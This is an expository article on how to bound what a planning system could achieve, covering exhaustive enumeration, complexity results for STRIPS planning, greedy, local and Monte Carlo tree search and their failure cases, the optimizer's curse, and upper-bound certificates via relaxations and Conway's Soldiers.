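# Bounding what a capable planning AI can achieve when exhaustive search is infeasible

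## What an upper bound on a planner is, and why finding good plans does not give one

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing a course of action by working out what it would lead to. Route finders, chess programs and factory schedulers all do this, and so does a language model that breaks a programming task into steps. There are usually far too many possible courses of action to check them all, so the system examines some of them and returns the best it has found. Anyone who relies on the system or has to guard against it still needs to know how much better it could have done. A delivery firm wants to know whether another week of computing could shorten its routes. Someone testing the defences of a computer network cares about the worst possible attack, which may be worse than any the test found.

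A *plan* is a sequence of actions or, when outcomes are uncertain or others are also acting, a rule (a *policy*) that picks each action from what the planner has observed so far. A *planner* is a system that searches for plans that score well on a stated objective. The *environment model* describes the possible states, the actions allowed in each, the outcomes of those actions, and the *score* of each result. When chance plays a part, a plan's score is normally its average score. The *optimum* is the highest score that any plan reaches in the environment model. A *lower bound* is a score that the optimum is certain to reach or exceed. An *upper bound* is a score that no plan in the model can exceed. The *gap* is the upper bound minus the lower bound.

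### A problem small enough to solve outright

A contractor has a budget of 10 units and can take on any of five jobs, each at most once.

| Job | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

A plan here is a subset of the five jobs, and its score is the total value of the jobs in it. Of the 2^5 = 32 subsets, 15 cost more than 10, which leaves 17.

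| Value | Affordable subsets with that value (cost in brackets) |
|---|---|
| 19 | B+C (10) |
| 18 | A+D+E (10) |
| 17 | A+D (9) |
| 15 | B+D+E (9) |
| 14 | A+E (7), B+D (8), C+D+E (9) |
| 13 | A (6), C+D (8) |
| 11 | B+E (6) |
| 10 | B (5), C+E (6) |
| 9 | C (5) |
| 5 | D+E (4) |
| 4 | D (3) |
| 1 | E (1) |
| 0 | no jobs (0) |

So the optimum is 19. Suppose someone without this list had found A+D, worth 17, and noticed that all five jobs together are worth 37. They would have a lower bound of 17 and an upper bound of 37, with a gap of 20. Both bounds are correct, but the upper one is not much use.

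### How fast the list grows

A planner with b choices at each of d steps faces b^d possible sequences. In tic-tac-toe the choices shrink from nine to one as the board fills up, so there are at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 games. Many end early, so the exact count is 255,168, and any computer can go through them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo, puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and b at about 250 and d at about 150 for Go. That gives roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

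These figures are rough (35 is typical of the middle of a chess game, when the pieces have room to move), and b^d is only roughly the number of plans. It overstates the work because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a study of chess with shuffled starting positions, found that this makes the number of positions grow more slowly than the number of move sequences. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, and a program that stores its evaluations need not evaluate any position twice.

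But b^d also understates the number of plans when there is an opponent, since a plan must then specify an answer to every possible reply. If a game has three choices at each turn, and one player moves, the other replies and the first moves again, there are 27 sequences of moves but 81 plans for the first player. This is because there are three opening moves, and for each one there are 3^3 ways to assign answers to the three possible replies.

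### Best in the model, best on a budget, best in the world

"How well could it do?" can mean three different things, and people often offer evidence about one of them as an answer to another.

One meaning is the optimum in the model, which depends only on the states, actions and scores. For the contractor, the optimum is 19 whether or not anyone finds B+C.

Another is the best score that a given planner reaches within a given *search budget*, meaning the computation, samples, tokens or money it may use to search. For example, a planner might go through the contractor's subsets in order of size, alphabetically within each size, with time for only ten. It scores the empty set, the five single jobs, A+B and A+C (both too expensive), A+D and A+E. It then stops, one subset before B+C, and returns A+D, which scores 17.

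Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this second meaning precise. They distinguish an agent's behaviour, a function f from everything perceived so far to an action, from the program that produces it on an actual machine. Perfect rationality, the classical ideal, requires the function with the highest value V(f, E) in an environment E, out of all functions. No machine can implement most of these functions, because their actions take too long to compute. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over programs. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M if no other program that M can run has a higher value in E, where a program's value takes into account the time it spends thinking.

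Their illustration is tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs. At least one of them has the best expected results, but nobody can say which. In simpler settings, the bounded-optimal program is easy to identify. Suppose an agent has three ways of reaching a decision, with expected qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If it must act within six seconds, the best expected quality it can achieve is 0.5. One more second raises that to 0.7, although the environment's optimum stays the same.

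As long as everything stays inside one model, the quantities line up:

score a given planner reaches ≤ score of the best program for that machine and budget ≤ optimum in the model

An upper bound on the optimum therefore applies to every planner that works within the model, however capable or well funded. One planner's measured score does not limit what a better program, or the same program with more time, could achieve.

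The remaining meaning is the best result reachable in the real world, and this can lie on either side of the model's optimum. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that searches to the end of the game before each move and then plays the best move against best replies. On a board without a clock this is perfect play. In a tournament the program loses on time. The contractor shows the opposite case: if the bank lets an overdraft of one unit pass, A+B becomes possible, and it is worth 23. The upper bound of 19 is still right about the model, and it is wrong about the contractor. (For planners that can choose from an open-ended range of actions, this is a large problem in its own right.)

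### Why a good plan is not a ceiling

A lower bound L means that *some* plan scores at least L, while an upper bound U means that *every* plan scores at most U.

One example is enough to prove the first claim. A+D costs 9 and is worth 17, which anyone can check with two additions, however the planner found it. The second claim covers every plan, including those nobody has thought of. One counterexample refutes it, but no number of plans that fall short of U will prove it. The ten-subset planner could truthfully report that nothing it examined beat 17.

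Even a near-perfect record does not put an upper bound on how well a planner could do. Silver and colleagues' single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs, but a version they ran on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine one.

To establish an upper bound, one needs an argument that disposes of plans in bulk. The contractor's problem has a short one. A together with B or C costs 11, so no affordable subset contains A and either of the other two. B and C together use up the whole budget, so they leave room for nothing else, and they are worth 19. Every other affordable subset contains at most one of A, B and C, and is therefore worth at most 13 + 4 + 1 = 18. That covers all 32 subsets without listing them. Larger problems call for more systematic methods, most of which start from a *relaxation*, an easier version of the problem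 whose optimum can only be higher. (Ignoring the budget is a crude relaxation; it produced the 37.)

One kind of bound can take far more effort to establish than the other in practice. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents the solution to a travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Because shorter is better here, the upper and lower bounds swap roles. Any actual tour gives an upper bound on the optimal length, while a lower bound is a claim about all tours.

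According to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju*, the team sent the table of walking times to Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading search program for such problems, in December 2024. An hour after receiving it, he had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, and the next day he had one of 15,386,177 seconds, about 178 days on foot. The Waterloo team then needed about two more months to prove that no tour is shorter. The whole computation took roughly 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines. We know from the proof, and could not have known from the tour alone, that the tour Helsgaun found in the first hour was within 0.1% of the optimum. The proof is also about a model, since it holds for the times in the table, which came from routing software.

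### What complexity theory says, and about which cases

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. The standard language for describing planning problems is called STRIPS. A STRIPS description consists of a list of conditions that are each true or false, a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. A list of v conditions can describe up to 2^v states. Helmert (2009), in *Computational complexity of classical planning*, identifies this as the source of the difficulty. Planning takes time polynomial in the size of the full map of states and transitions, but that map can be exponentially larger than the description.

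Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

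Bylander brought optimal planning into this scheme by turning it into the yes-or-no question of whether a plan of k steps or fewer exists. This question is equally hard in general, and its answer gives a bound. A "yes" means that the shortest plan has at most k steps, and a "no" means that every plan needs more than k. So a method that quickly found the exact optimum of every planning problem would also quickly solve everything else in PSPACE. Researchers assume that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

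Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that planning is NP-hard even when each action has only one precondition and one effect. They also report that nobody knows whether this case is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to check quickly.

The plan itself can be too long to serve as that short proof. Bäckström and Jonsson note in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* that with v true-or-false conditions, the shortest plan can have 2^v − 1 steps, which is over a billion for v = 30. Checking even a lower bound step by step then takes a lot of computation.

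Bäckström and Jonsson also bound the time planning takes. For a large family of planning problems with v true-or-false conditions, they show that time of about 2^((1+ε)v) is enough for any ε > 0, and that 2^((1−ε)v) is not enough for any ε > 0. The second result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that, roughly, no method for testing whether a logical formula can be true is much faster than trying every assignment of true and false. Each added condition about doubles the worst-case time, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more conditions in the same time. Heuristic search, which uses estimates to look in promising places first, gives no advantage in the worst case.

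Given the assumptions, the theorems rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to succeed on every problem. They do not limit how well a planner can score, because it may still find the optimum of a hard problem through good heuristics or luck. They also do not rule out loose upper bounds, which can take very little computation, as with the bound of 37, which required only one sum.

These results also concern worst cases. If the assumptions hold, every fast method fails on some problems, but a particular problem may or may not be one of them. Bylander allows that heuristic methods may solve most instances efficiently, though not all.

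The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard as well, and the Waterloo team's results show that size alone is a poor guide to how much work a proof takes. In 2018 a tour of 49,687 UK pubs took 18 months and about 250 years of processor time, and the proof split the problem into 557,271 subproblems. The Korean tour has over 30,000 more stops, but it took three months and 2,121 subproblems. The team had changed its methods in between to keep the number of subproblems down. According to the University of Waterloo account, the new methods may just have been lucky on this one example, and computations of this size take too much processor time to repeat often enough to find out.

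## Getting a lower bound: searching for good plans

Any plan with a known score gives a lower bound, but the search method affects how high that bound is likely to be. Each method relies on an assumption about where good plans are, and tends to give a loose bound when that assumption is wrong.

### Greedy choice, best-first search and local search

A *greedy* method builds a plan one piece at a time, always adding the piece that looks best at that moment and never removing one. For the contractor, a natural measure is value per unit of cost, which is about 2.17 for job A, 2 for B, 1.8 for C, 1.33 for D and 1 for E. The greedy method takes A, skips B and C because neither fits into the remaining 4 units, and then takes D and E. This plan is worth 18, one less than the optimum.

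Greedy choice can go badly wrong when an attractive early piece blocks a better combination later. Suppose the budget is 10, one job costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 10 and is worth 10. The greedy method takes the small job, has too little budget left for the large one, and returns 2. For problems of this kind, if each job fits the budget on its own, the better of the greedy plan and the most valuable single job is always worth at least half the optimum. A guarantee like this also turns a lower bound into an upper bound. The contractor's 18 beats the best single job (13), so the optimum is at most 36.

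*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) cites a stronger guarantee for problems with diminishing returns, where a piece never adds more value to a collection after the collection has grown. If the planner picks a fixed number of pieces and no piece does harm, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimal value.

*Best-first search* keeps a list of the partial plans it has generated and always extends the one with the best estimate, which comes from a rule called a *heuristic*. Even a crude heuristic can work on a small problem. Suppose the contractor's program rates each partial plan by the value collected so far. From the empty plan it generates the five single jobs. It then extends A to A+D, and A+D to A+D+E, which leaves no money for another job. A greedy method would stop here. Best-first search returns to its list, extends A+E without finding anything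 new, and then extends B. This produces B+C, worth 19, on the sixth extension (counting the empty plan). A program limited to five extensions would have returned A+D+E, worth 18.

On larger problems the list can fill the computer's memory, and a heuristic that underrates the start of the best plan can keep it at the bottom of the list for the whole search. (An *admissible* heuristic, which never underrates a partial plan, can also help to prove an upper bound.)

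*Local search* starts from a complete plan and makes small changes as long as they improve the score. Suppose the program can add a job, drop a job, or swap one job for another, and always makes the best available change. Starting with no jobs, it goes to A, then A+D, then A+D+E. It stops there because every feasible plan one change away is worse, and B+C is several changes away.

The usual remedy is to restart from a random plan. Of the contractor's 17 affordable subsets, seven lead to the optimum, B+C, under this rule, and the other ten to A+D+E. If each start is equally likely, one run finds the optimum with probability 7/17 (41%), and five runs all miss it with probability (10/17)^5 (7%). So restarts work well when a reasonable share of starting points leads to a good plan. We can count that share here because we have the full list of plans.

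### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* uses random trials instead of a heuristic. The program builds a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are the available actions. Each trial has four steps.

1. *Selection*: the program moves down the tree from the root, choosing a branch at each node by a fixed rule, until it reaches a node with an untried action.
2. *Expansion*: it tries that action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
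3. *Simulation*: it continues to the end, picking actions at random or by some quick rule. This is a *playout*.
4. *Backup*: it adds the result to the running average of every node it passed through.

The best-known selection rule is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, write it as follows for scores between 0 and 1. At a node with p visits so far, the program picks the branch i with the highest value of

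X_i + √(2 ln p / n_i)

where X_i is the average result of branch i and n_i is the number of times the program has tried it. The square root is a bonus for branches with few trials. Suppose a node has had 100 visits. One branch has an average of 0.6 over 90 trials, and the other has an average of 0.4 over 10. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so the totals are 0.92 and 1.36, and the program tries the weaker-looking branch next. The bonus of a neglected branch keeps growing slowly, so UCT never abandons a branch for good, and in the limit it finds the best one.

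In a problem with no chance and no opponent, each playout is a complete plan with an exact score, so the best playout so far is a valid lower bound even if the averages are misleading. When outcomes depend on chance, one good playout may have been lucky, so the program has to estimate a policy's average score over many runs.

UCT uses a branch's average result in early trials as a guide to the best plan inside it, so the quality of the search depends on how often that average is a fair guide. UCT's guarantee holds in the limit of many trials, but it does not specify how many are needed to get close to that limit.

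### Sparse sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) gives a sampling method with a guarantee that holds after a finite amount of computation. The method applies to problems in which a planner observes a state, chooses one of k actions, collects a reward of size at most R_max, and moves to a new state at random. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is less than 1. The planner has a simulator that takes any state and action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state.

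The algorithm tries every action C times from the current state in the simulator, then does the same from each state it reaches, down to depth H. It gives the states at depth H a value of zero and works back up. An action's value is its reward plus γ times the average value of the C sampled next states, and a state's value is that of its best action. The planner takes the best action in the current state and repeats the computation in the next state.

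Kearns and colleagues prove that the resulting policy scores within ε of the optimum from every state if H and C are large enough. With V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) and λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4, it is enough to take

H = log_γ(λ/V_max), rounded up

C = (V_max²/λ²) × [2H ln(kH·V_max²/λ²) + ln(R_max/λ)]

and the work for each decision grows as (kC)^H. The number of states does not appear anywhere. The algorithm does not need to learn how likely each next state is, only what the next state is worth on average, and the accuracy of a sample average depends on the sample size and the spread of the values. The same C therefore works for ten states or infinitely many.

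The number of samples, (kC)^H, grows exponentially with H. Take two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. This is an easy case because rewards more than a few steps ahead hardly count. Even so, λ = 0.00625, H = 9 and C is about 27 million, which makes (kC)^H about 4 × 10^69. Kearns and colleagues also describe a version that samples less at deeper levels and needs roughly the square root of that number, which is still about 6 × 10^34. If each action has only one possible outcome, one sample of each is enough, and the tree has only 2^9 = 512 branches at its lowest level. Another option is to run the algorithm with C = 3, which needs about 6^9, or ten million, samples. The resulting policy might be good, and its average score would still give a lower bound, but the guarantee of coming within ε would no longer hold.

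No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in general. Kearns and colleagues show this with a binary tree of depth H in which one randomly chosen leaf carries a reward and everything else is worth zero. A planner that knows the problem only through the simulator can find the leaf only by trying paths, which takes on the order of 2^H calls. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the relevant depth is about 45, so the search takes around 3 × 10^13 calls. Real problems usually contain some hints about where the rewards are, and practical search methods depend on them.

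### How sampled search misses good plans

The hints can also be misleading. Coquelin and Munos constructed a problem in which a planner makes D decisions in a row and can leave or continue at each one. Leaving at the first decision earns (D − 1)/D, leaving at the second earns (D − 2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing every time earns 1. With D = 16, the first two rewards for leaving are about 0.94 and 0.88.

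Until the search first reaches the reward of 1, every reward it has found further along the chain is smaller than the reward for leaving now. If UCT tries leaving first, it therefore continues from a decision only when it has done so less often than it has left, so the number of visits at least doubles with each step back towards the start. By the time the search first reaches the end of a chain of 16, it must have visited the second decision at least 2^14 = 16,384 times. At the first decision, the average reward for continuing is at least 1/16 below that for leaving, so the bonus for continuing has to be at least 1/16. If p is the number of trials, this requires √(2 ln p / 16,384) ≥ 1/16, so ln p ≥ 32 and p is at least e^32, or about 8 × 10^13. Checking all 65,536 leaves of the full tree one by one would have been far quicker.

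This calculation uses the exponential step only once. Coquelin and Munos applied it at every level and concluded that the time grows like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with D. Their proof contained an oversight, which Orseau and Munos (2024) repaired in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. They also showed that the selection rule used by AlphaGo and its successors can require a number of trials doubly exponential in D, roughly 2^(2^D) but with a number somewhat smaller than D in the upper exponent.

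This example does little harm to a lower bound, since UCT finds the 0.94 straight away. But if every reward for leaving were half as large, the best plan would be worth more than twice what the search had found, and the same argument would apply to a somewhat longer chain. Coquelin and Munos propose a larger bonus that avoids this failure. With that bonus, however, the program divides its trials almost equally between the branches for a time exponential in the depth, even when one branch is obviously better.

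Their chain is artificial. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, looked for a similar problem in chess. They define a *trap* as a position that a player enters by their own move and from which the opponent can force a win. A trap's level measures how long the forced win is, and an exhaustive search to depth k + 1 always detects a level-k trap. They took 200 games played by grandmasters and 200 in which a program chose each move at random with probability 1/3. They stopped the games at various points and checked whether the player to move could fall into a shallow trap. After 47 moves (counting each side's moves separately), the player could do so in roughly 12% of the grandmaster games and up to 15% of the others.

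They then let UCT examine as many positions as an exhaustive search would need to examine to find the trap. On this scale −1 is a certain loss, so the correct value of every trap move is −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

Each row comes from a single board. For levels 5 and 7, UCT rates a losing move almost as highly as its top choice. This may be because it did not try the trap move often enough, so Ramanujan and colleagues tested this by starting the search inside the trap. UCT solved the level-3 trap quickly. In the level-5 trap, its value stayed above −0.15 even with ten times the effort of exhaustive search, and it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win, following lines that looked promising.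 For level 7, it found the forced win in some runs and missed it in others.

The version of UCT tested in chess had no trained judgement of positions, which later programs such as AlphaZero do have, so the figures do not measure those programs' play. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, however, compares UCT with exhaustive-style search in the board game Mancala, where both do quite well with little tuning. The chess result still matters for bounds because a plan in a game must hold up against every reply. UCT's −0.066 for a move that is really worth −1 is an average over replies, so it is not a lower bound on what the move achieves against a good opponent.

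### A search that fails until its budget is large enough

The capability-gated experiments by Hassoon and Dredze have no opponent. A planner with a budget of 30 units must work out what one part of a hidden electronic circuit does. It can take measurements at the edge of the circuit, which uses little of this budget but reveals almost nothing about that part. Or it can build a series of tools, each needed to build the next, until the last one makes a precise measurement possible. Building a tool provides no information in itself. Each stage also includes useless tools, and every tool uses 3 units.

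A greedy planner that always chose the action with the most expected information per unit of cost built no tools and failed in all 100 randomly generated circuits. The 63% guarantee does not apply here because returns do not diminish. Several actions in a row add nothing, and then one adds a great deal. A planner that looked H steps ahead, counting the final measurement, succeeded when the chain had fewer than H tools and failed otherwise. Hassoon and Dredze's planner, which adds an estimate of what the missing tools will cost, succeeded in all 100 circuits at an average cost of 9.2.

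They then tested UCT, with random playouts of up to 18 steps and a correct model of which tool unlocks which. The table shows how many circuits out of ten it solved, by the number of playouts before each action.

| Problem | 100 playouts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tools needed, 2 useless ones per stage | 0 | 10 | 10 | not reported |
| 4 tools needed, 8 useless ones per stage | 0 | 7 | 10 | not reported |
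| 5 tools needed, 2 useless ones per stage | not reported | 6 | 7 | at least 9 |

In the easiest problem, UCT solved none of the ten circuits with 30 or 100 playouts, but solved all ten with 300. Some progress also didn't show up in the success rate. With 100 playouts in the problem with four tools, UCT built all four in every circuit but failed to use them.

UCT kept finding better plans with more computation, even after it had begun to succeed every time. In the four-tool problem, its average cost fell from 17.5 with 1,000 playouts to 15.4 with 10,000. The planner that estimates the cost of tools averaged 15.3.

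Each setting had only ten circuits, so the exact location of each threshold is uncertain. Hassoon and Dredze designed the problem to bring out this failure, and they say that their results do not establish how common such chains are in real scientific work. The experiments still show that a sampling planner can go from complete failure to complete success when its budget increases modestly and nothing else changes.

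### When the best score is partly luck

So far, we have mostly assumed that the planner can compute a plan's score exactly, but the score is often an estimate from a limited number of simulated runs. The highest estimate then tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and each gets one score with independent, normally distributed noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average. Reporting 2.5 as a lower bound on the optimum would be wrong, because the optimum is 0.

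*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and studied its size. With three equally good options and noise of standard deviation 1, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average, and with ten options by 1.54. The error grows slowly after that, reaching about 4.9 for a million options. But a planner that scores millions of plans on one noisy run each can still produce an impressive score from noise alone.

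The effect occurs even when the options differ in true value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let the *winner* be the plan with the highest score and the *champion* the plan with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the champion's, and its true value is at most as high. The winner's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the champion's. Noise in the scores doesn't affect which plan is the champion, so the champion's average error is zero. The winner's average error therefore cannot be negative.

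When the options' true values are far apart, the highest-scoring option is usually the best one, and its score is only slightly too high on average. An error in Smith and Winkler's original simulation made this bias appear to shrink faster than it does as the gaps widen. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option scores highest 73% of the time, and the highest score is too high by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

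The remedy is to choose the plan first and then score it again on fresh samples. The new noise didn't influence the choice, so the new average is unbiased. If the chosen plan from the example gets 100 fresh runs, their average will be close to 0, with a standard error of 0.1. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors, or 0.16, from that average gives a valid lower bound in about 95% of such exercises. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the contractor's 18, which anyone can check by addition, but anyone who needs more confidence can do more runs.

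The bias comes back if an experimenter uses the fresh scores to choose again. Suppose the experimenter gives ten equally good finalists 100 fresh runs each and reports the highest of the new averages. That figure will be too high by about 0.15, which is 1.54 times the standard error. The experimenter can avoid this by using the fresh runs to pick a finalist and a further set of runs to score it.

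Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction, which needs no new samples. It pulls each score towards the average, by an amount that depends on a prior belief about how much true values vary between plans. If true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is equally large, a score of 2.5 becomes 1.25. With the same noise but a standard deviation of only 0.1 in true values, it becomes about 0.02. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. The corrected score is a sensible estimate if the prior is right, but it is not a bound.

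Neither correction deals with an error in the simulator itself. If the simulator overrates every plan that uses a certain action, fresh runs will overrate them again.

### When a search stops improving

The contractor's local search stopped at A+D+E, one short of the optimum, while Keld Helsgaun's search for a tour of the Korean bars stopped at the optimum. Nobody could have told from the search records alone whether either search had reached the optimum.

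When a search stops, it has sometimes proved that no plan in a certain set is better than the one it found. When local search stops at A+D+E after trying every single change, it has shown that none of the five affordable plans one change away is worth more than 18, which is a modest result. A best-first search that empties its list without discarding anything has gone through every plan, so its best score is the optimum. On large problems, the search nearly always runs out of memory or money first.

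Short of that, a long run without improvement is evidence that no better plan exists, to the extent that the search would probably have found one. Five random restarts that all end at 18 would be fairly good evidence if we knew that any better plan would be reached from 41% of starts. In an unsolved problem, we don't know that share. In Kearns and colleagues' tree with one rewarded leaf, every playout that misses the leaf scores zero. At depth 30, a million random playouts have a 99.9% chance of all missing it, and the search would then show no improvement even though a better plan exists.

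Agreement between different methods can mislead in the same way. Greedy choice by value per unit of cost, greedy choice by value alone and local search from the empty plan all give the contractor A+D+E. Their agreement doesn't confirm that this is the best plan, because all three methods begin by taking A, and no plan containing A is worth more than 18.

When a search stops finding better plans, one way to judge whether any exist is to take a similar problem, hide a known good plan in it, and see whether the search finds that plan with the same budget. If the search usually misses it, the lack of improvement on the real problem is very weak evidence that no better plan exists. If the search usually finds it, there is some reason to think the real problem has no better plan of that kind. Plans whose early steps look bad, like the full set of tools in Hassoon and Dredze's circuits, need a separate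 test.

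## Proving an upper bound when actions have known outcomes

When every action has a single known outcome, most proofs of an upper bound replace the problem with an easier one that can be solved exactly.

### The relaxation principle

One problem is a *relaxation* of another if every plan in the original problem has a counterpart in the relaxation that scores at least as much. Dropping a constraint, adding actions, overstating scores and telling the planner in advance how chance events will turn out all produce relaxations. The best score in the relaxation is an upper bound on the best score in the original, because the original's best plan has a counterpart in the relaxation that scores at least as much.

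This argument needs the relaxation's true optimum or an upper bound on it. The value of a merely good plan for the relaxation is not enough. For example, if the contractor ignores the budget, doing job A alone is a possible plan worth 13, but that does not prove that no plan is worth more than 13.

Ignoring the budget gave a bound of 37. A less drastic relaxation keeps the budget but lets the contractor do part of a job for the same fraction of its cost and value. The best plan is then easy to find, because the contractor can take jobs in descending order of value per unit of cost until the money runs out. Job A uses 6 units, and the remaining 4 pay for four fifths of job B. The total value is 13 + 8 = 21, so no plan made of whole jobs is worth more than 21.

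A sceptic can check the 21 without trusting that procedure. Suppose the contractor has to pay 2 for each unit of budget. At that price A costs 12 and is worth 13, a profit of 1. B breaks even, and C, D and E lose 1, 2 and 1. A plan's value can therefore exceed twice the budget it uses by at most 1. It can use at most 10 units, so its value is at most 20 + 1 = 21. The price of 2 is a *certificate* for this bound. Any other non-negative price also gives a valid bound, though perhaps a looser one. At a price of 1.5, A, B and C make profits of 4, 2.5 and 1.5, so the bound is 15 + 8 = 23.

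We can close the rest of the gap by splitting the plans into those with A and those without it. With A, neither B nor C fits, so the best total is 18. Without A, the best fractional plan is B+C, which uses the budget exactly and is worth 19. So 19 is an upper bound for all plans, and B+C reaches it.

We can also get there without splitting. A and B together cost 11, which is more than the budget, so in any real plan the fraction of A plus the fraction of B is at most 1. The same goes for A and C. The fractional plan worth 21 breaks the rule for A and B, since it has all of A and 0.8 of B. With both rules added, the best fractional plan is worth 19. We can check that none is worth more by adding 1.5 times the budget rule, 2.5 times the rule for A and B, and 1.5 times the rule for A and C. The right-hand side is 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19. On the left, the five jobs have weights of 13, 10, 9, 4.5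 and 1.5, each at least as large as the job's value. Rules that every real plan obeys but the current relaxed plan breaks are called *cutting planes*.

### A certificate for plans of any length

The price argument is a case of something more general. Let V be a function that assigns a number to every state, and suppose that

- V(s) ≥ reward + V(s′) for every action that leads from a state s to a state s′
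- V(s) ≥ final score at every state s where a plan can end

If V meets both conditions, no plan can score more than V(start). For a plan that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and collects rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the first condition gives V(s₀) ≥ r₁ + V(s₁) ≥ r₁ + r₂ + V(s₂), and so on until V(s₀) ≥ r₁ + … + rₙ + V(sₙ). By the second condition, we can replace V(sₙ) with the final score, so V(s₀) is at least the plan's total score. The bound holds for plans of any finite length.

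For the contractor, let V be twice the remaining budget, plus 1 if A is still available. Taking A earns 13 and lowers V by 13, and taking B earns 10 and lowers V by 10. Every other job lowers V by more than it earns. V is never negative, even when the contractor stops, so total earnings can't exceed its starting value of 20 + 1 = 21.

Setting V to the best total still obtainable from each state always gives the exact optimum, but computing that V amounts to solving the problem. In practice, people look for a formula that gives a looser bound and is much easier to check.

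In route finding and many other planning problems, the planner minimises a cost, so the inequalities reverse. A heuristic h estimates the remaining cost from each state to the goal, and it is *admissible* if it never overestimates that cost. Checking this directly would require knowing the lowest-cost plan from every state. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) uses two conditions that are easier to check: h is zero at every goal, and no action lowers h by more than the action costs. Together they imply that h is admissible, for the same reason that V is an upper bound.

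A* is the standard search method that uses such a heuristic. For each state it has reached, it records g, the lowest known cost of getting there. It then repeatedly selects the state with the lowest g + h among those not yet extended, and extends it. When A* selects a goal state, the plan leading there is optimal. If a lower-cost plan existed, some state along it would have a lower g + h and not yet be extended, so A* would have selected that state first.

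Relaxations are a common source of admissible heuristics. In a STRIPS problem, the planner can ignore every effect that makes a condition false. Once a condition becomes true in this *delete relaxation*, it stays true, so the cheapest relaxed plan costs no more than the cheapest real one. Training a neural network to imitate an admissible heuristic doesn't preserve admissibility. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a noisy copy that always loses it.

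### Conway's Soldiers

A puzzle that John Conway devised in 1961 shows how useful a good V can be. A horizontal line divides an infinite board of squares. The player places any finite number of soldiers below the line, at most one per square. In each move, one soldier jumps horizontally or vertically over a neighbouring soldier into an empty square just beyond, and the player removes the soldier that was jumped over. The goal is to find how far above the line a soldier can get.

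In the peg game Conway's Soldiers, the starting army can be any size, so exhaustive search is impossible. But Conway proved that no army can reach the fifth row.

Let the target be any square in row 5, and let x = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, which satisfies x² + x = 1. Each square has weight x^d, where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from it to the target, so the target has weight 1. Let V be the total weight of the occupied squares. There are three kinds of jump.

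- A jump towards the target removes soldiers at distances d + 2 and d + 1 and puts one at distance d. The weight lost is x^(d+2) + x^(d+1) = x^d(x² + x) = x^d, which is exactly the weight gained.
- A jump away from the target removes soldiers at d and d + 1 and puts one at d + 2, so V falls.
- A jump across the target's own row or column starts and ends at the same distance and removes a soldier in between, so V falls.

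V therefore never rises. Now add up the weights of all the squares below the line. The top row of these has one square at distance 5, two at distance 6, two at distance 7, and so on. Its total is

x⁵ + 2x⁶ + 2x⁷ + … = x⁵(1 + x)/(1 − x) = x²

because 1 + x = 1/x and 1 − x = x². Each row further down has x times the weight of the row above it, so the whole region weighs x² + x³ + x⁴ + … = x²/(1 − x) = 1. A finite army leaves some of those squares empty, so it starts with V below 1. A soldier on the target would make V at least 1, which is impossible.

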